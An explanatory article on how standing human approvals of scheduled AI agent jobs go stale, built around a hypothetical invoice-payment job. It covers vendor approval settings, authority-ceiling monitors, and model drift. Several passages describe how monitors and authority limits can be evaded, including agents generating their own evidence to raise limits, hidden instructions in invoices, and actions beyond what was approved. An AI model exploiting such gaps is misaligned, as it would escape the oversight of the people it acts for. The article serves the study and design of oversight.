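# When a recurring autonomous AI job needs fresh human approval

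## Recurring AI jobs and how people approve them

A recurring AI job is a saved task that an AI agent runs repeatedly, on a schedule or in response to an event, with nobody watching each run. For example, it might sort new bug reports every weeknight or check a company's servers each morning. A person sets up the job and approves it once, and every later run relies on that standing approval. How long the approval remains valid depends on what has changed since the person gave it.

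An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. The model reads its instructions and writes a request, such as to look up a purchase order. The software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next request, until the work is done. Each kind of action the model can request is a tool. Some tools only read (search a mailbox) and others write (send a message, delete a file, pay a bill). A connector is a ready-made link to an outside service such as Gmail or Slack, and it comes with a set of tools. It often works through the user's own account, so the agent acts there in the user's name. For example, Anthropic warns that Slack messages and code changes made by a scheduled task in Claude Code, a programming agent, appear as the user's own.

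The software that runs an agent can pause after the model requests an action, show a person what the agent is about to do, and wait for a yes or a no before carrying it out. Answering this permission prompt takes a few seconds when someone is at the keyboard. If a scheduled job runs while nobody is there, the prompt goes unanswered, and the makers of scheduled agents have dealt with this in quite different ways.

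### The invoice job

In a hypothetical example, the finance manager of a mid-sized company sets up a weekly AI job that reads about 120 supplier invoices, matches them to purchase orders and schedules payments under $5,000. The job sends larger payments and unmatched invoices to a clerk. The manager tests the job, reads the results, turns it on and records exactly what was approved. That record is the approved baseline, meaning the state of the job at the last human approval.

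| Part of the job | What the manager recorded (illustrative) |
| :- | :- |
| Model | The name of the language model in use on the day of approval |
| Instructions | A one-page prompt on how to match invoices and what to leave for the clerk |
| Tools | Read the invoice mailbox, look up purchase orders, schedule a bank payment |
| Data sources | The mailbox, the purchase-order records, the supplier list with bank details |
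| Limits | One run a week, each payment under $5,000 |

The job's settings page is a poor substitute for this record because it shows the current version of the job, including any later edits.

One decision by the manager covers roughly 6,240 invoices a year. The $5,000 limit applies to each payment, not to the total, so in an extreme week when every invoice is just under the limit, the job could pay almost $600,000 without breaking any rule the manager set.

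### An action, a type of action, a whole job

The smallest thing a person can approve is a single action, such as paying a $1,180 invoice to a particular supplier. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes a card that shows the app and the proposed action, with a button marked "Allow" or "Allow once". The approval covers only that action. The invoice job could therefore produce more than a hundred cards a week, and a person who has to click through that many may well stop reading them.

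A person can also approve a type of action. Some users see "Allow low-risk actions" or "Always allow" on the same card, which let later actions through without a new prompt. OpenAI does not offer "Always allow" to members of company-managed workspaces or for actions that need additional safety review, which may include purchases and other financial transactions. This caution makes sense for payments, because the manager who clicks "Always allow" after seeing $1,180 go to a familiar supplier may also be approving a later payment of $4,900 to a supplier just added to the list, unless another rule prevents it.

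A person can also approve a whole job in advance, after judging the instructions, the tools and perhaps a test run, but before most of the invoices exist. This kind of approval covers the most payments, and the approver knows the least about each one. It is also hardest to establish afterwards what the person agreed to, because users of current products seldom give this approval in one explicit act. They usually give it through a combination of "always allow" clicks, default settings and a saved prompt.

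### Scheduled work in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule* compares the company's three ways to schedule work. Cloud tasks run on Anthropic's servers by default and continue when the user's laptop is closed. Desktop tasks run on the user's own machine. The `/loop` command repeats a prompt inside a session that the user keeps open.

For a cloud task the user does not choose how often to be asked. Anthropic normally starts each run in "auto mode", in which a classifier model allows or blocks the actions that would otherwise wait for a person. A run still stops for a human answer in some cases, for example when an action matches a rule that calls for asking, or when the classifier has blocked the agent repeatedly. (Anthropic's comparison table, on a page that still uses the older name "routines" for cloud tasks, lists them as never prompting. The more detailed account is the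 better guide.)

By default, a new cloud task includes every connector on the user's account, and a run can write through them as well as read. A finance manager who had linked a calendar, a chat system and a customer database for other purposes would give the invoice job access to all three by leaving the defaults unchanged. Anthropic tells users to remove connectors the task does not need. It limits network access by default to a list of common development sites and cloud services, but connectors use a separate route that does not depend on that list.

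At the start of each run, the agent receives the saved prompt as its assignment and carries it out. But the start of a run proves only that an authorised session on the account stored the prompt earlier. Anthropic therefore does not treat the prompt as live input from the user, and holds that it "can't act as approval or consent for actions during the run". Text that an outside system sends when it starts a run is labelled as untrusted data, and the agent is to ignore any instructions in it unless otherwise instructed in the saved prompt.

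In the invoice job, then, the line "schedule payment for every matched invoice" gives the agent its task but doesn't count as the manager's approval of any particular payment. That seems right, since nobody can agree in January to an invoice that arrives in June. Oddly, though, because the prompt doesn't count as consent and no person is present, an ordinary run goes ahead on the classifier's judgement. People contribute to the approval almost entirely through the settings, which determine the job's connectors, its network access and when it has to ask.

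For desktop tasks, the user picks a permission mode for each task, and any general "allow" rules in the user's settings also apply. To keep later runs from stalling on a permission prompt, Anthropic advises users to click "Run now" after creating the task, watch for prompts and select "always allow" for each one. Later runs then skip most of these prompts. The saved approvals appear in an "Always allowed" panel on the task's page, where the user can revoke them. Some tools are marked as requiring approval on every call and don't offer "always allow". A task can change its own prompt or schedule only if a person starts the run and approves the change each time.

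The panel is useful because it gives the user a list to check. Its weakness is that the list comes from a trial run on one batch of invoices, and the manager approves the tools having seen only that batch. Suppose a supplier's first credit note (money owed back to the company) arrives in week seven. If handling it requires a tool that nobody approved, the run stalls and someone finds out. It is worse if the agent misreads the note as an ordinary invoice and uses the approved payment tool, because the payment can go through without anyone noticing.

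Loops inside an open session inherit the session's permissions and expire after seven days. When the user starts a loop without a prompt, Claude Code supplies a built-in one for routine code maintenance. Anthropic lets earlier consent carry forward in this case, but the agent may push code or delete something only to continue what the conversation has already authorised. Unlike in the cloud, this consent is in a conversation the user took part in and can scroll back through.

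### Scheduled agents from OpenAI and Microsoft

Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, handles approval differently when it runs on a schedule. OpenAI says that with a person present and the standard automatic settings, Codex asks before it edits files outside its workspace or runs a command that needs the network. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, scheduled runs use an approval policy of "never" where the organisation permits it, so Codex doesn't ask. A sandbox instead limits the files, network and apps it can reach. In the two restricted sandbox modes, a call that exceeds those limits fails unless the user has put that command on a list of exceptions. In the third mode, full access, the agent can change files and use the network without asking, and OpenAI warns of elevated risk. OpenAI advises users to try the prompt by hand before scheduling it, then to review the first few outputs.

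ChatGPT's ordinary scheduled tasks still require approval for some actions, and the task may pause until the user responds. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* advises users to check for a pending approval if a task seems to have stopped.

Companies can build a shared workspace agent for a repeated process, and it can run on a schedule, on request or when another system calls it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* lists "Always ask" as the default for write actions. The builder can change that to "Never ask", or choose a setting for each action where the app allows it. The builder makes this choice even when other people run the agent, according to OpenAI's guidance for administrators. OpenAI's product announcement lists editing a spreadsheet and sending an email as steps sensitive enough to require an approval prompt.

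Workspace agents also have a feature similar to the invoice job's $5,000 limit. A builder can describe a restriction in plain language, such as sending email only to addresses at one company, and the software turns it into a rule for the builder to review. OpenAI calls these rules action constraints and offers them only for supported apps. They limit the requests an agent can send to an app but do not filter what the app returns. A constraint might stop a $7,000 payment, but it would not catch a forged $4,000 invoice that the mailbox returned along with the real ones.

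In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, which its *Introducing dots* presents as always-on agents. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that a Dot with no assigned task looks for ways to help, with read-only access to the owner's apps while it does so. Actions that could affect the owner's accounts or share information must first pass an automatic check called auto-review. One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication; the agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for the tester's approval before sending it. On December 2 OpenAI extended Dots to its cheaper Plus plan and announced that they are on by default for Enterprise customers. The announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, gives a similar example in which the agent starts a refund request once the user approves.

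Both stories show a person approving a single action, but OpenAI also describes Dots as taking on "ongoing responsibilities", which is closer to approving a whole job. The specialist agents that OpenAI previewed at the September launch come closer still, since each has its own identity and credentials for one defined job. Riley lists procurement and invoice processing among the jobs OpenAI tested internally. Customers begin with pilots in which OpenAI's engineers help define what the agent is responsible for, so the example of the invented finance manager is only slightly ahead of what is on the market.

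Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which looks after services running in Microsoft's cloud, has the opposite default to workspace agents (SRE stands for site reliability engineering). The form for a new scheduled task sets the agent's autonomy level to "Autonomous" by default, which lets it act without approval, and Microsoft's tutorial tells the reader to leave the optional fields as they are. The alternative is "Review" mode. A user who selects "Autonomous" while editing a task sees an information icon that leads to an acknowledgment covering the agent's boundaries, the limitations of AI models, the user's responsibilities and liability. The default is harmless for the tutorial's sample task, which only reads health data and writes a summary, but it gives the agent much more power when a task's tools can change a live system.

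A manager who accepted every default would get an invoice job that handles payment approval differently depending on the maker. A workspace agent would ask for approval before each payment. A Claude Code cloud task would leave the decision on most payments to a classifier. An agent with Microsoft's default would pay without asking, if it had a payment tool.

### Who looks at the job again

The makers' advice on checking recurring jobs mostly covers the first days. Anthropic recommends a trial run, OpenAI recommends checking the first few outputs, and Microsoft suggests opening the history after the first scheduled run. After that, users can review runs if they choose to. OpenAI's "Scheduled" tab, which it compares to an inbox, shows each task's latest result and run history. Microsoft keeps a full conversation for every run.

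It can be unclear who should review a recurring job. A Claude Code cloud task belongs to one person's account, and Anthropic does not share it with teammates, so if the finance manager moves to another post, the successor will not find the invoice job among their own tasks. With a workspace agent, several colleagues may be able to rewrite the instructions and publish a new version, so the last person to change the job may never have approved it. Azure SRE Agent applies a saved edit immediately, and the next run uses it. Users can optionally give the task an end date or a maximum number of runs.

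Suppose the manager approved the invoice job in January and it has now paid bills for forty weeks. At some point it needs a fresh approval, which means that someone with current information decides the job may continue. The makers let the company decide who gives this approval and whether a date, a change to the job or a run of bad results should trigger it.

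## What an approval covers and how it goes out of date

The finance manager approved the invoice job once, in January, and the weekly runs rely on the permission this created in the settings. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on limiting what agents may do, defines an approval as an explicit confirmation by a user or reviewer, and a permission as the rule that allows a specific operation. The manager based the approval on what was true that day, but the permission stays the same until someone edits it, so it applies in week forty just as it did in week one.

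### Stale, too broad, withdrawn or never given

A standing approval is stale if it is still in force but something the approver relied on is no longer true. The approver relied on something if, had it been false at the time, they would have refused, narrowed or postponed the approval.

Suppose that in January an accounts assistant phones every supplier who reports new bank details, and changes the supplier list only once the supplier confirms them. The manager counts on these calls when approving the payment job. In May the assistant leaves and nobody takes over the calls. The approval is stale from then on, even though the model, the instructions and the $5,000 limit haven't changed and the job may go on paying the right people for months.

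Approvals can have other faults that need different remedies. If the manager wrongly believed that someone had made the calls, the approval was mistaken from the start. A trigger based on changes would never catch this, because nothing changed.

An approval can also be too broad from the start. The invoice job has a limit on each payment but none on the weekly total. If the manager never meant to allow unlimited weekly spending, the approval was already flawed in January, regardless of what changed later. The manager should add a weekly limit without waiting for a review date.

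If the manager withdraws the approval, the agent has no permission to make later payments, however good the reasons for the approval were in January. Other actions were never approved. For example, an approval to pay invoices may be valid, but it doesn't cover emailing a supplier to ask for a discount, even if the agent finds a way to do so.

Lawyers have long distinguished these cases for people who act on behalf of others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which sets out American rules, requires an agent to act only within the scope of the authority given. A withdrawal takes effect once the agent has notice of it. Authority also ends without a withdrawal if circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the person who gave it would no longer agree. This last rule is close to staleness, and under the Restatement, authority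 depends on the situation when the agent acts, not when the agent was appointed.

A bookkeeper who learned that nobody was confirming bank details any more ought to stop and ask. This rule works because a bookkeeper can notice the change. The invoice job reads a mailbox, some purchase orders and a supplier list, and none of them shows that the assistant has left. So an event that might end a bookkeeper's authority does not change the job's permission. Outsiders may not notice the event either. Under the Restatement, an agent can keep "apparent authority" after the real authority has ended, for as long as a third party reasonably believes the agent still has real authority. A bank that receives a payment order with working credentials is in much the same position as that third party, although this is only a comparison, because the Restatement defines agency as a relationship between persons.

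*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses a wider term, "authorization decay", for authority that becomes stale, excessive or ambiguous as work goes on. Putting an expiry date on the agent's access token (the digital credential that lets it into a system) solves only part of the problem, because the token can stay valid after the task ends. For example, the invoice job's bank credential might work until December, regardless of what happened to the phone calls in May.

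### Why a change can undo an approval

The argument for asking a person again has three premises:

1. An approval is a judgement about the likely effects of a job.
2. The judgement rests on assumptions about the job and its surroundings.
3. When an assumption fails, the judgement no longer supports the permission.

If all three hold, someone has to judge again or the permission should end.

Plenty of real approvals don't fit the first premise. A user who clicks "always allow" so that a trial run won't stall has hardly judged anything. Such an approval can't meaningfully go out of date, because the user relied on nothing in particular when giving it; it was defective from the start. The argument therefore applies only to approvals that somebody thought about. The premise is also a little too narrow, because people approve who does the work as well as its results. The manager may have agreed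 to one AI provider because the company's lawyers had checked its contract, and might object to another provider even if every payment came out the same.

The second premise is hard to apply because nobody can list all the assumptions. The manager relied on the phone calls, the bank's software, and a personal habit of reading the weekly summary, which stops when the manager changes jobs. The manager never thought about most of these. Asking what the manager would have done if an assumption had been false separates the important ones from the trivial ones, but the answer is a guess, and it becomes less reliable once the manager has left.

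*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from aviation certification, recommends that a governance document name the events that end its validity, the interval after which someone must check it anyway, and the person responsible for starting the check. According to the paper, no current AI governance instrument does this, and the default is "implicit permanent validity". For the invoice job, this would take a few extra lines in the approved baseline, which would help with the phone calls only if the manager thought to mention those calls.

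The third premise is too strong. An approval can rest on several reasons. If the purchasing team also checks bank details, losing the phone calls weakens the case for the job without destroying it. An assumption can also turn out wrong in a way that helps, as when the manager expected 120 invoices a week and now there are 60. And payments can stay correct long after an approval goes out of date. A safer premise is that when an assumption fails, nobody should rely on the old judgement until someone has checked whether the remaining reasons are enough. This weaker premise still supports the conclusion that a person should review the job.

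There is some experimental evidence that a change in surroundings alone can undo a correct approval. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) used five simulated systems that adjust themselves as conditions change. They checked actions that the systems proposed, then applied the same rule-based check to the same actions eight simulator steps later. The verdict changed in 5.3% of cases in a system that distributes computing jobs and in 48.4% in a network of connected devices. Those figures include actions that went from unacceptable to acceptable, but among actions that passed the first check, between 3.4% and 24.7% had become unacceptable. Because the actions and the rule stayed the same, only the surroundings can explain the changed verdicts.

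The effect of an approval's age varied between systems. In the device network, the verdict had changed in nearly 48% of cases after a single step, and waiting longer made little difference. In a simulated online marketplace, the share rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight. These percentages don't apply to a weekly job with a human approver, because the approver in these systems was a numerical threshold and a step can last a fraction of a second.

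Shraga and colleagues also estimated how long each approval would last by dividing the gap between the current reading and the limit by the recent rate of change. As an illustration, suppose a manager would accept 10 unmatched invoices a week, and the weekly number starts at 4 and grows by one a month. The approval would last about six months, or three if the number grew twice as fast. With this method, at most 1.8% of the approvals that the software let through had become invalid by the eighth step. The method fails if the reading jumps suddenly, and someone has to know which reading to follow.

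A new model doesn't by itself make the approval stale, and a manager who would have accepted the change in January did not rely on the old model. So the manager has a point if they object to this focus on assumptions because they wanted only correct payments, are still getting them, and never cared which model made them.

But in January the manager couldn't see the outcomes. The manager expected good ones because of the model, the instructions, the test run and the phone calls, and when those change, the case for the next payment changes too. The manager also sees only some of the outcomes. Zhou and Zhang point out that finishing a task does not show that the agent stayed within its authority. In their example, an assistant preparing a report can process the records locally or use a hosted service, which passes the records to another company. The invoice job could likewise pay all 120 bills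 correctly while sending every supplier's bank details to an outside text-recognition service, and the list of payments would not show this.

The objection is strongest for jobs whose results are quick to check and easy to reverse, which is nearly true of a weekly summary of bug reports but not of a bank payment to a fraudster.

### A fixed ceiling and a list of permitted changes

In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) give a formal model of when a user's permission remains valid after an agent changes, for instance by storing memories, gaining tools or passing work to other agents. They separate competence (what the agent can work out), affordance (what actions its tools make possible) and authority (what effects the surrounding system will permit). A better model might let the job read smudged invoices that used to go to the clerk, and a new connector might let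 it send email, but neither change authorizes the job to do more.

In the model, a permission fixes three things at the start:

- The **effect ceiling**, written B, is the set of all effects the agent may ever have under this permission.
- The **active authority**, written P, is the part of B that the agent may use at the moment. It can start small.
- The **transition envelope** is the list of kinds of change that the permission will survive.

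Active authority can move after that. The software running the agent proposes a new level, and a monitor outside the agent's control works out

P = proposed authority ∩ B

where ∩ means the overlap between the two sets. A reduction always goes through. An increase, or a swap of one power for another, also requires evidence of a kind specified at the start. Only the user can replace B, by giving a new permission.

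Suppose the manager sets the ceiling at payments under $5,000 to listed suppliers, but starts the job at $1,000 and allows an increase after eight weeks without an error. After eight clean weeks, the software proposes raising the limit to $3,000. That is within the ceiling, so the job gets the full increase. If the software later proposes $8,000, the job gets only the part within the ceiling, which is payments under $5,000.

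The transition envelope is a separate test of what has changed since the approval. If any change is of a kind the manager didn't list, the monitor suspends the permission before the next action that needs it. Suppose the manager listed new purchase orders and new invoice layouts but not a new model. If the provider then replaces the model, the next run can't pay even a $40 bill. A spending limit alone would have allowed that payment. Zhang and Zhang treat this as the central case, in which the effects are still within bounds but the agent is no longer the one the user assessed.

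They prove that no series of changes can push the agent's effects beyond the ceiling, because an action's effects lie within what the agent requested, the request lies within P, and P lies within B. The proof depends heavily on three assumptions: every effect passes through the monitor, the agent cannot alter the monitor, and each request covers everything the action will do.

The last of these could easily fail in an ordinary company. The IT department might replace the payment tool with one that also copies each invoice to an outside analytics firm. The monitor would still allow any payment within the limit, and the copy would go out with it. Zhang and Zhang construct a similar case, in which a programming agent's test results go to a network server that the monitor doesn't account for, and show that the number of forbidden effects can then grow without limit. Their proof also deals with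 effects one at a time. Reading bank details and writing to the clerk may each be allowed, but together they can leak the details to someone who shouldn't have them.

They sort the changes that matter into six classes. The table applies these to the invoice job.

| Class of change | Illustrative example | What Zhang and Zhang suggest |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Control state | The provider replaces the model, or a colleague rewrites the matching instructions | Assess the agent again, and continue only if the envelope includes this kind of change |
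| Capability | IT connects a second bank account | Work out what the agent can now do, then cut its authority back or request a new permission |
| Delegation | The agent starts passing foreign invoices to a second agent | Give the second agent only the authority its part of the work needs |
| Task or phase | The job goes from drafting payments to sending them | Tie authority to the phase, with an explicit gate between phases |
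| Trust context | The agent saves a line from a supplier's email as a rule for later runs | Track where the rule came from, and review it before high-impact actions |
| Enforcement | Someone switches off the check that blocks payments to unlisted suppliers | Stop, and require a route for such changes that the agent cannot use |

The classes overlap, since a saved line from an email is also a new instruction. They serve as a checklist, and whether a change on the list requires fresh approval depends on the envelope, which somebody has to write. If a manager excludes every model change, the job will be suspended whenever the provider updates the model, but allowing every model change gives up the protection. The ceiling is hard to set for the same reason. Zhang and Zhang admit that a high ceiling guarantees little and a low one interrupts useful work, and they have no general method for choosing.

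Their firmest rule is that good performance may never raise the limit. The agent produces much of the evidence about its own performance, so if a good record could raise the limit, the agent would partly control an increase that benefits it. The record may also cover the wrong thing. Forty weeks of matching honest invoices don't show how the job would handle a clever forgery, or an invoice with instructions to the agent hidden in the text.

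Now suppose the company raised the limit automatically after each clean quarter, from $5,000 to $20,000 and then to $100,000. A patient fraudster could send small, genuine invoices until the limit was high enough. Zhang and Zhang prove that, in general, if the agent can produce the evidence for every step by itself, the only limit the system guarantees is the highest one. By that reasoning, the company accepted payments of up to $100,000 on the first day.

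A good record can still raise active authority up to the ceiling, because a false record could at worst take the job to a limit the manager had already accepted. The manager can also read the record and personally raise the ceiling, which counts as a fresh approval. An independent audit is better evidence than the job's own history because the agent can't produce the audit itself. Since evidence doesn't expire once earned, active authority tends to rise to the ceiling and stay there. Zhang and Zhang therefore suggest removing any authority the agent hasn't used for a while.

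All of this is theory. Zhang and Zhang made no measurements and leave later studies to find out how often permissions outlive a change, how often a harmless change would cause a suspension, and how often users would have to approve again. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that the problem is real. It found that approvals left over from ordinary tasks covered from about a tenth to all of the later actions that would otherwise have needed approval, depending on the product.

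### Evidence that is valid but no longer applies

The departure of the assistant who made the phone calls doesn't fit neatly into any of the six classes, unless the company counts the calls as part of the job's enforcement. A change entirely outside the company fits even less well. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) covers such changes by asking what evidence supports an agent's authority and whether it still fits the circumstances.

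The main example is an agent that trades shares. Its owners tested it and allowed it to trade on its own, assuming that prices would not swing too violently and that there would be enough buyers and sellers. Then a severe disruption hits the market and both assumptions fail. The model, strategy, tools and credentials have not changed. The test results are genuine and unaltered, but they describe how the agent trades in a calm market.

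Shajari calls such evidence valid but not applicable. A piece of evidence counts only if it is both:

evidence counts = valid now AND applicable to the present situation

Valid evidence supports claims such as "this agent can trade safely on its own". The owner's policy uses those claims to determine the agent's level of authority, always below a ceiling the owner has set. When the market changes, some evidence is no longer valid, a claim loses its support, and the agent's authority shrinks even though nobody has edited the policy.

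The distinction applies to the invoice job. Suppose criminals start breaking into suppliers' email accounts and sending invoices that are perfect except for the bank details. The January test run is still valid, and repeating it would give the same result. But the test used genuine invoices, and the manager now needs to know how the job handles fraudulent ones. An expiry date on the test results wouldn't have helped if the break-ins began the week after the test.

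Shajari built a prototype connected to a simulated broker and tried several scenarios. In one, the market went from normal to unfamiliar and back while the agent and the validity of its evidence stayed the same. When the market became unfamiliar, the largest permitted order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and the agent lost the right to trade with real money. Both permissions were restored when the market returned to normal. The owner's ceiling stayed at $30,000.

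Another scenario applied two policies to the same change in circumstances. The cautious policy allowed orders of up to $1,000 and no real trading, while the more tolerant one allowed orders of up to $5,000 and let real trading continue. So what should happen after the evidence is lost depends on the policy. Two finance managers could agree that the January test no longer applies, but one might stop the job while the other lowers the limit to $500.

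Shajari also distinguishes changes that are relevant to an authorisation from changes that alter what the agent is allowed to do. A change is relevant if it could affect the evidence, the claims, a policy condition or the approval of a particular action. It is "authority-material" only if a new assessment leads to a different level of authority.

Suppose an outside firm takes over the invoice company's supplier list. The change is relevant because the manager relied on how the company maintained the list. Someone checks and learns that the firm phones suppliers to confirm new bank details, as the assistant did. The change is therefore relevant but not material, and the job keeps its $5,000 limit. If the firm had not made these calls, the limit might have dropped.

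A relevant change can also affect a single action without changing the general permission. In Shajari's example, a trading agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and an $8,000 order has received the separate compliance clearance it needs. If the compliance department withdraws that clearance while the order is waiting, the $10,000 limit still applies, but the order should no longer go out. The software can ensure this only if it checks the clearance again when the order would take effect.

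Nobody can know whether a relevant change is material before reviewing it. A trigger therefore has to respond to relevant changes, and some reviews will leave the job unchanged. The manager may find these reviews annoying, but they don't mean the trigger was wrong. Irrelevant changes should not trigger a review. In a simple test of this, the prototype kept the agent's authority the same when a dashboard's colour theme changed.

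The tests show little more than that the mechanism works as its designer intended. Shajari had specified in advance which evidence depended on which market conditions. The tests covered irrelevant changes and changes that altered authority, but not relevant changes that leave authority as it was. Shajari does not claim that the list of dependencies was complete or that the method prevents harm in other fields.

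The two models also treat unexpected changes differently. Zhang and Zhang's transition envelope suspends the permission when the monitor detects a change the user didn't list. Shajari's dependencies leave the permission in place if nobody linked the change to any evidence or rule. The envelope would probably stop jobs too often, while dependencies would miss any change the company forgot to link. For a job that pays bills, stopping too often seems better, at least until people start approving without reading. Neither model helps with a change that nobody detects.

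### Is it still the job the manager approved?

Over a year, a company replaces the model, provider, matching software and bank connection used by its invoice payment job. The new version makes the same payments as the old one on every saved invoice. Is the approval out of date?

According to Zhang and Zhang, a switch of provider can produce an agent that the user never approved, even if every effect stays the same, so whether the approval still holds depends on whether the envelope allows the switch. Similarly, under the definition of staleness, the approval is stale if the manager chose the old provider for its contract, but not if the manager cared only about the payments and the effects are identical for every possible invoice.

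But nobody ever has that second piece of knowledge. The company knows only that the two versions agree on the invoices it tried, while the manager's concern in January was about invoices nobody had seen yet. So in practice, replacing everything requires a person's review, even if the review is brief and ends in approval.

**Only the stage of the work changes.** Suppose a job prepares payments for two months and a clerk releases them. The job then starts releasing them itself, using the same bank tool, model and instructions. Comparing the old and new settings might show no difference. Zhang and Zhang use moves like this, from drafting to sending or from testing to deployment, to show that an agent can need more authority even when all its parts stay the same.

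Whether this approval is stale depends on what the manager agreed to. If the manager approved a job that prepares payments, the January approval is still valid for preparing them, but it never covered releasing them, and the company needs a new permission for that. But suppose the manager approved full use of the bank tool, knowing that the clerk would check each payment before it went out. If the clerk then moves to another department and the bank's software starts releasing payments automatically, the approval still covers the releases, but it is stale because the manager's reason for giving it is gone. The company then needs a new judgement about whether to allow them. The bank statement looks the same in both cases.

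**A job can change through many small edits, none of them important.** In March a colleague tells the agent to match on supplier name and amount when an invoice has no order number, because one supplier always forgets it. In June the purchasing team gets the right to add suppliers to the list without going through accounts. In September someone lets the job create a missing purchase order for any invoice under $500, to clear a backlog. Each edit solves a real problem, and a reviewer who saw only that edit would probably accept it.

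Together, the edits let anyone in purchasing add a supplier, send an invoice for $490 and have it paid, even though nobody ordered anything. The manager had assumed that every payment matched a real order. The September edit made that assumption false, so the approval went out of date then, even though that edit was no worse than the others.

Zhang and Zhang call this compositional drift and describe it as the main open problem in their model. In their example, an agent adds a software package and later edits a configuration file. The envelope permits both changes, but together they open a network connection. The envelope can't catch this because it tests changes one by one. As a partial remedy, they have the monitor estimate, before each action, everything the agent could now bring about by combining its permitted actions, and compare that with the ceiling. Calculating this exactly is impossible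 in general, so the monitor has to overestimate and will sometimes stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong.

A simpler option for the person reviewing the invoice job is to compare the current version with the approved January baseline instead of last week's version. This comparison shows all three edits together, which makes the $490 invoice much easier to foresee.

Some drift has no such turning point. If the job accepts a 1% difference between invoice and order in January, and someone raises that limit by half a percentage point every month, it will accept 6.5% by December. The manager would have said no at some point, but probably couldn't name the month. The definition of a stale approval doesn't identify it either, so a company that wants a clear answer has to choose a figure in advance, as part of its rules for small changes that add up.

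## Changes to the model and its instructions

The approved baseline for the invoice job contains the name of a language model and a one-page prompt. The model or the prompt can change without the finance manager doing anything, and sometimes without anyone at the company knowing.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's models and found that the later version did much worse on some of them. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that part of the drop came from a change in format. For example, the later version put formatting marks around its computer code, and the test counted code with those marks as broken. Their objection is fair as a point about the model's ability, but a format change can still break software that has to run the code. Even one stray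 symbol can cause a failure in a job that passes payment details to a bank's system.

### What a model name fixes

A pinned model is a version fixed by exact name, so the provider's newer versions do not replace it automatically. With other names, the underlying model can change. OpenAI's `chat-latest` points to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records updates to it in June, August and October. OpenAI recommends its other models for production work, so using `chat-latest` to pay a company's bills goes against that advice.

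A job that specifies a model by name can still end up running a different one. Databricks resells access to other companies' models and promises customers a minimum period to move off a retired model. If the original maker gives less notice than that, Databricks' *Retired models policy* lets it temporarily redirect requests to a similar version, such as from 3.0 to 3.1. The replacement must cost the same and be backwards compatible, but it can still make a different decision about an invoice.

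An administrator can also change the model. In Claude Code's desktop tasks, a user can leave the model menu on a default that the organisation sets. According to Anthropic, a catch-up run, which starts when the app opens after a missed run, may use the account's own default instead, so two runs of the same task in the same month could use different models. To find out which model the default stands for, the user has to start a run and read the name in its session. The manager should do this in January, because writing "default" in the approved baseline would not identify the model.

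### When the provider retires a pinned model

Pinning only postpones the change, because the provider eventually shuts the old model down and requests to it fail. The table gives the minimum notice that OpenAI promises and that Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations*. The Google entry comes from Kim's *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of how software developers cope with these shutdowns.

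| Provider | Notice before shutdown |
| :- | :- |
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image generators, possibly two weeks for previews |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models |
| Google | An "earliest" shutdown date for generally available Gemini models, at least two weeks' notice for previews |

OpenAI can shorten its timetable for safety or compliance reasons. In October 2026 it gave users of several GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 versions three months' notice.

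Suppose the manager pinned Claude Sonnet 4.5 in January 2026. Anthropic announced on September 30 that it would retire the model on November 30, so the company would have had two months to choose, test and approve a replacement. Anthropic emails customers who actively use a model through its own API, but tells those who use it through a cloud platform to check retirement dates themselves. Kim found project teams that learned of a retirement only from an error message, and notes that the email may go to a contractor who set up the account.

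Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for changes that moved an application off a retired model. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that 82% of these migrations came after the shutdown date. Not all of those applications had broken. Two people who read a sample classed 40% of the late migrations as repairs to a working product and 45% as planned changes with no mention of a fault. Longer notice went with earlier action: 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, but only 13% of those from OpenAI's Assistants API, which had a year's notice. (Leaving the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which may itself have encouraged planning.)

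In 8% of the genuine migrations, the application hid the error, and one feature for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. An invoice job with the same fault might report each week that there was nothing to pay.

About 93% of the migrations only replaced one model name with another in the code, and fewer than 5% of the programmers' notes mentioned a test suite. Many standing approvals probably become outdated this way. A programmer under pressure to get payments moving again changes one name, usually to the successor the provider recommends, and nobody thinks of it as a decision for the finance manager.

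The replacement may also reject old settings. Anthropic's newer models return an error if a request changes `temperature`, a setting that controls how much answers vary. If a manager had approved the job with a low temperature to keep decisions consistent, the job would have to run without that setting.

### Faults under an unchanged name

A model runs on the provider's servers, through software that the customer never sees. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced a run of complaints about Claude to bugs in that software. The models' names did not change while the bugs were active. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers, and the affected users' follow-up requests were likely to go to the same wrong server. InfoQ (2025) reports that this bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, on August 31. A second bug corrupted the output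 of three models for four to nine days, and a third affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

It happened again the next spring, in the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes between March 4 and April 20, 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning, and edited its standing instructions to the model. The changes did not affect customers who called the models directly. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Most scheduled runs are never idle that long, but one that had waited overnight for someone to answer a permission prompt could have been affected.

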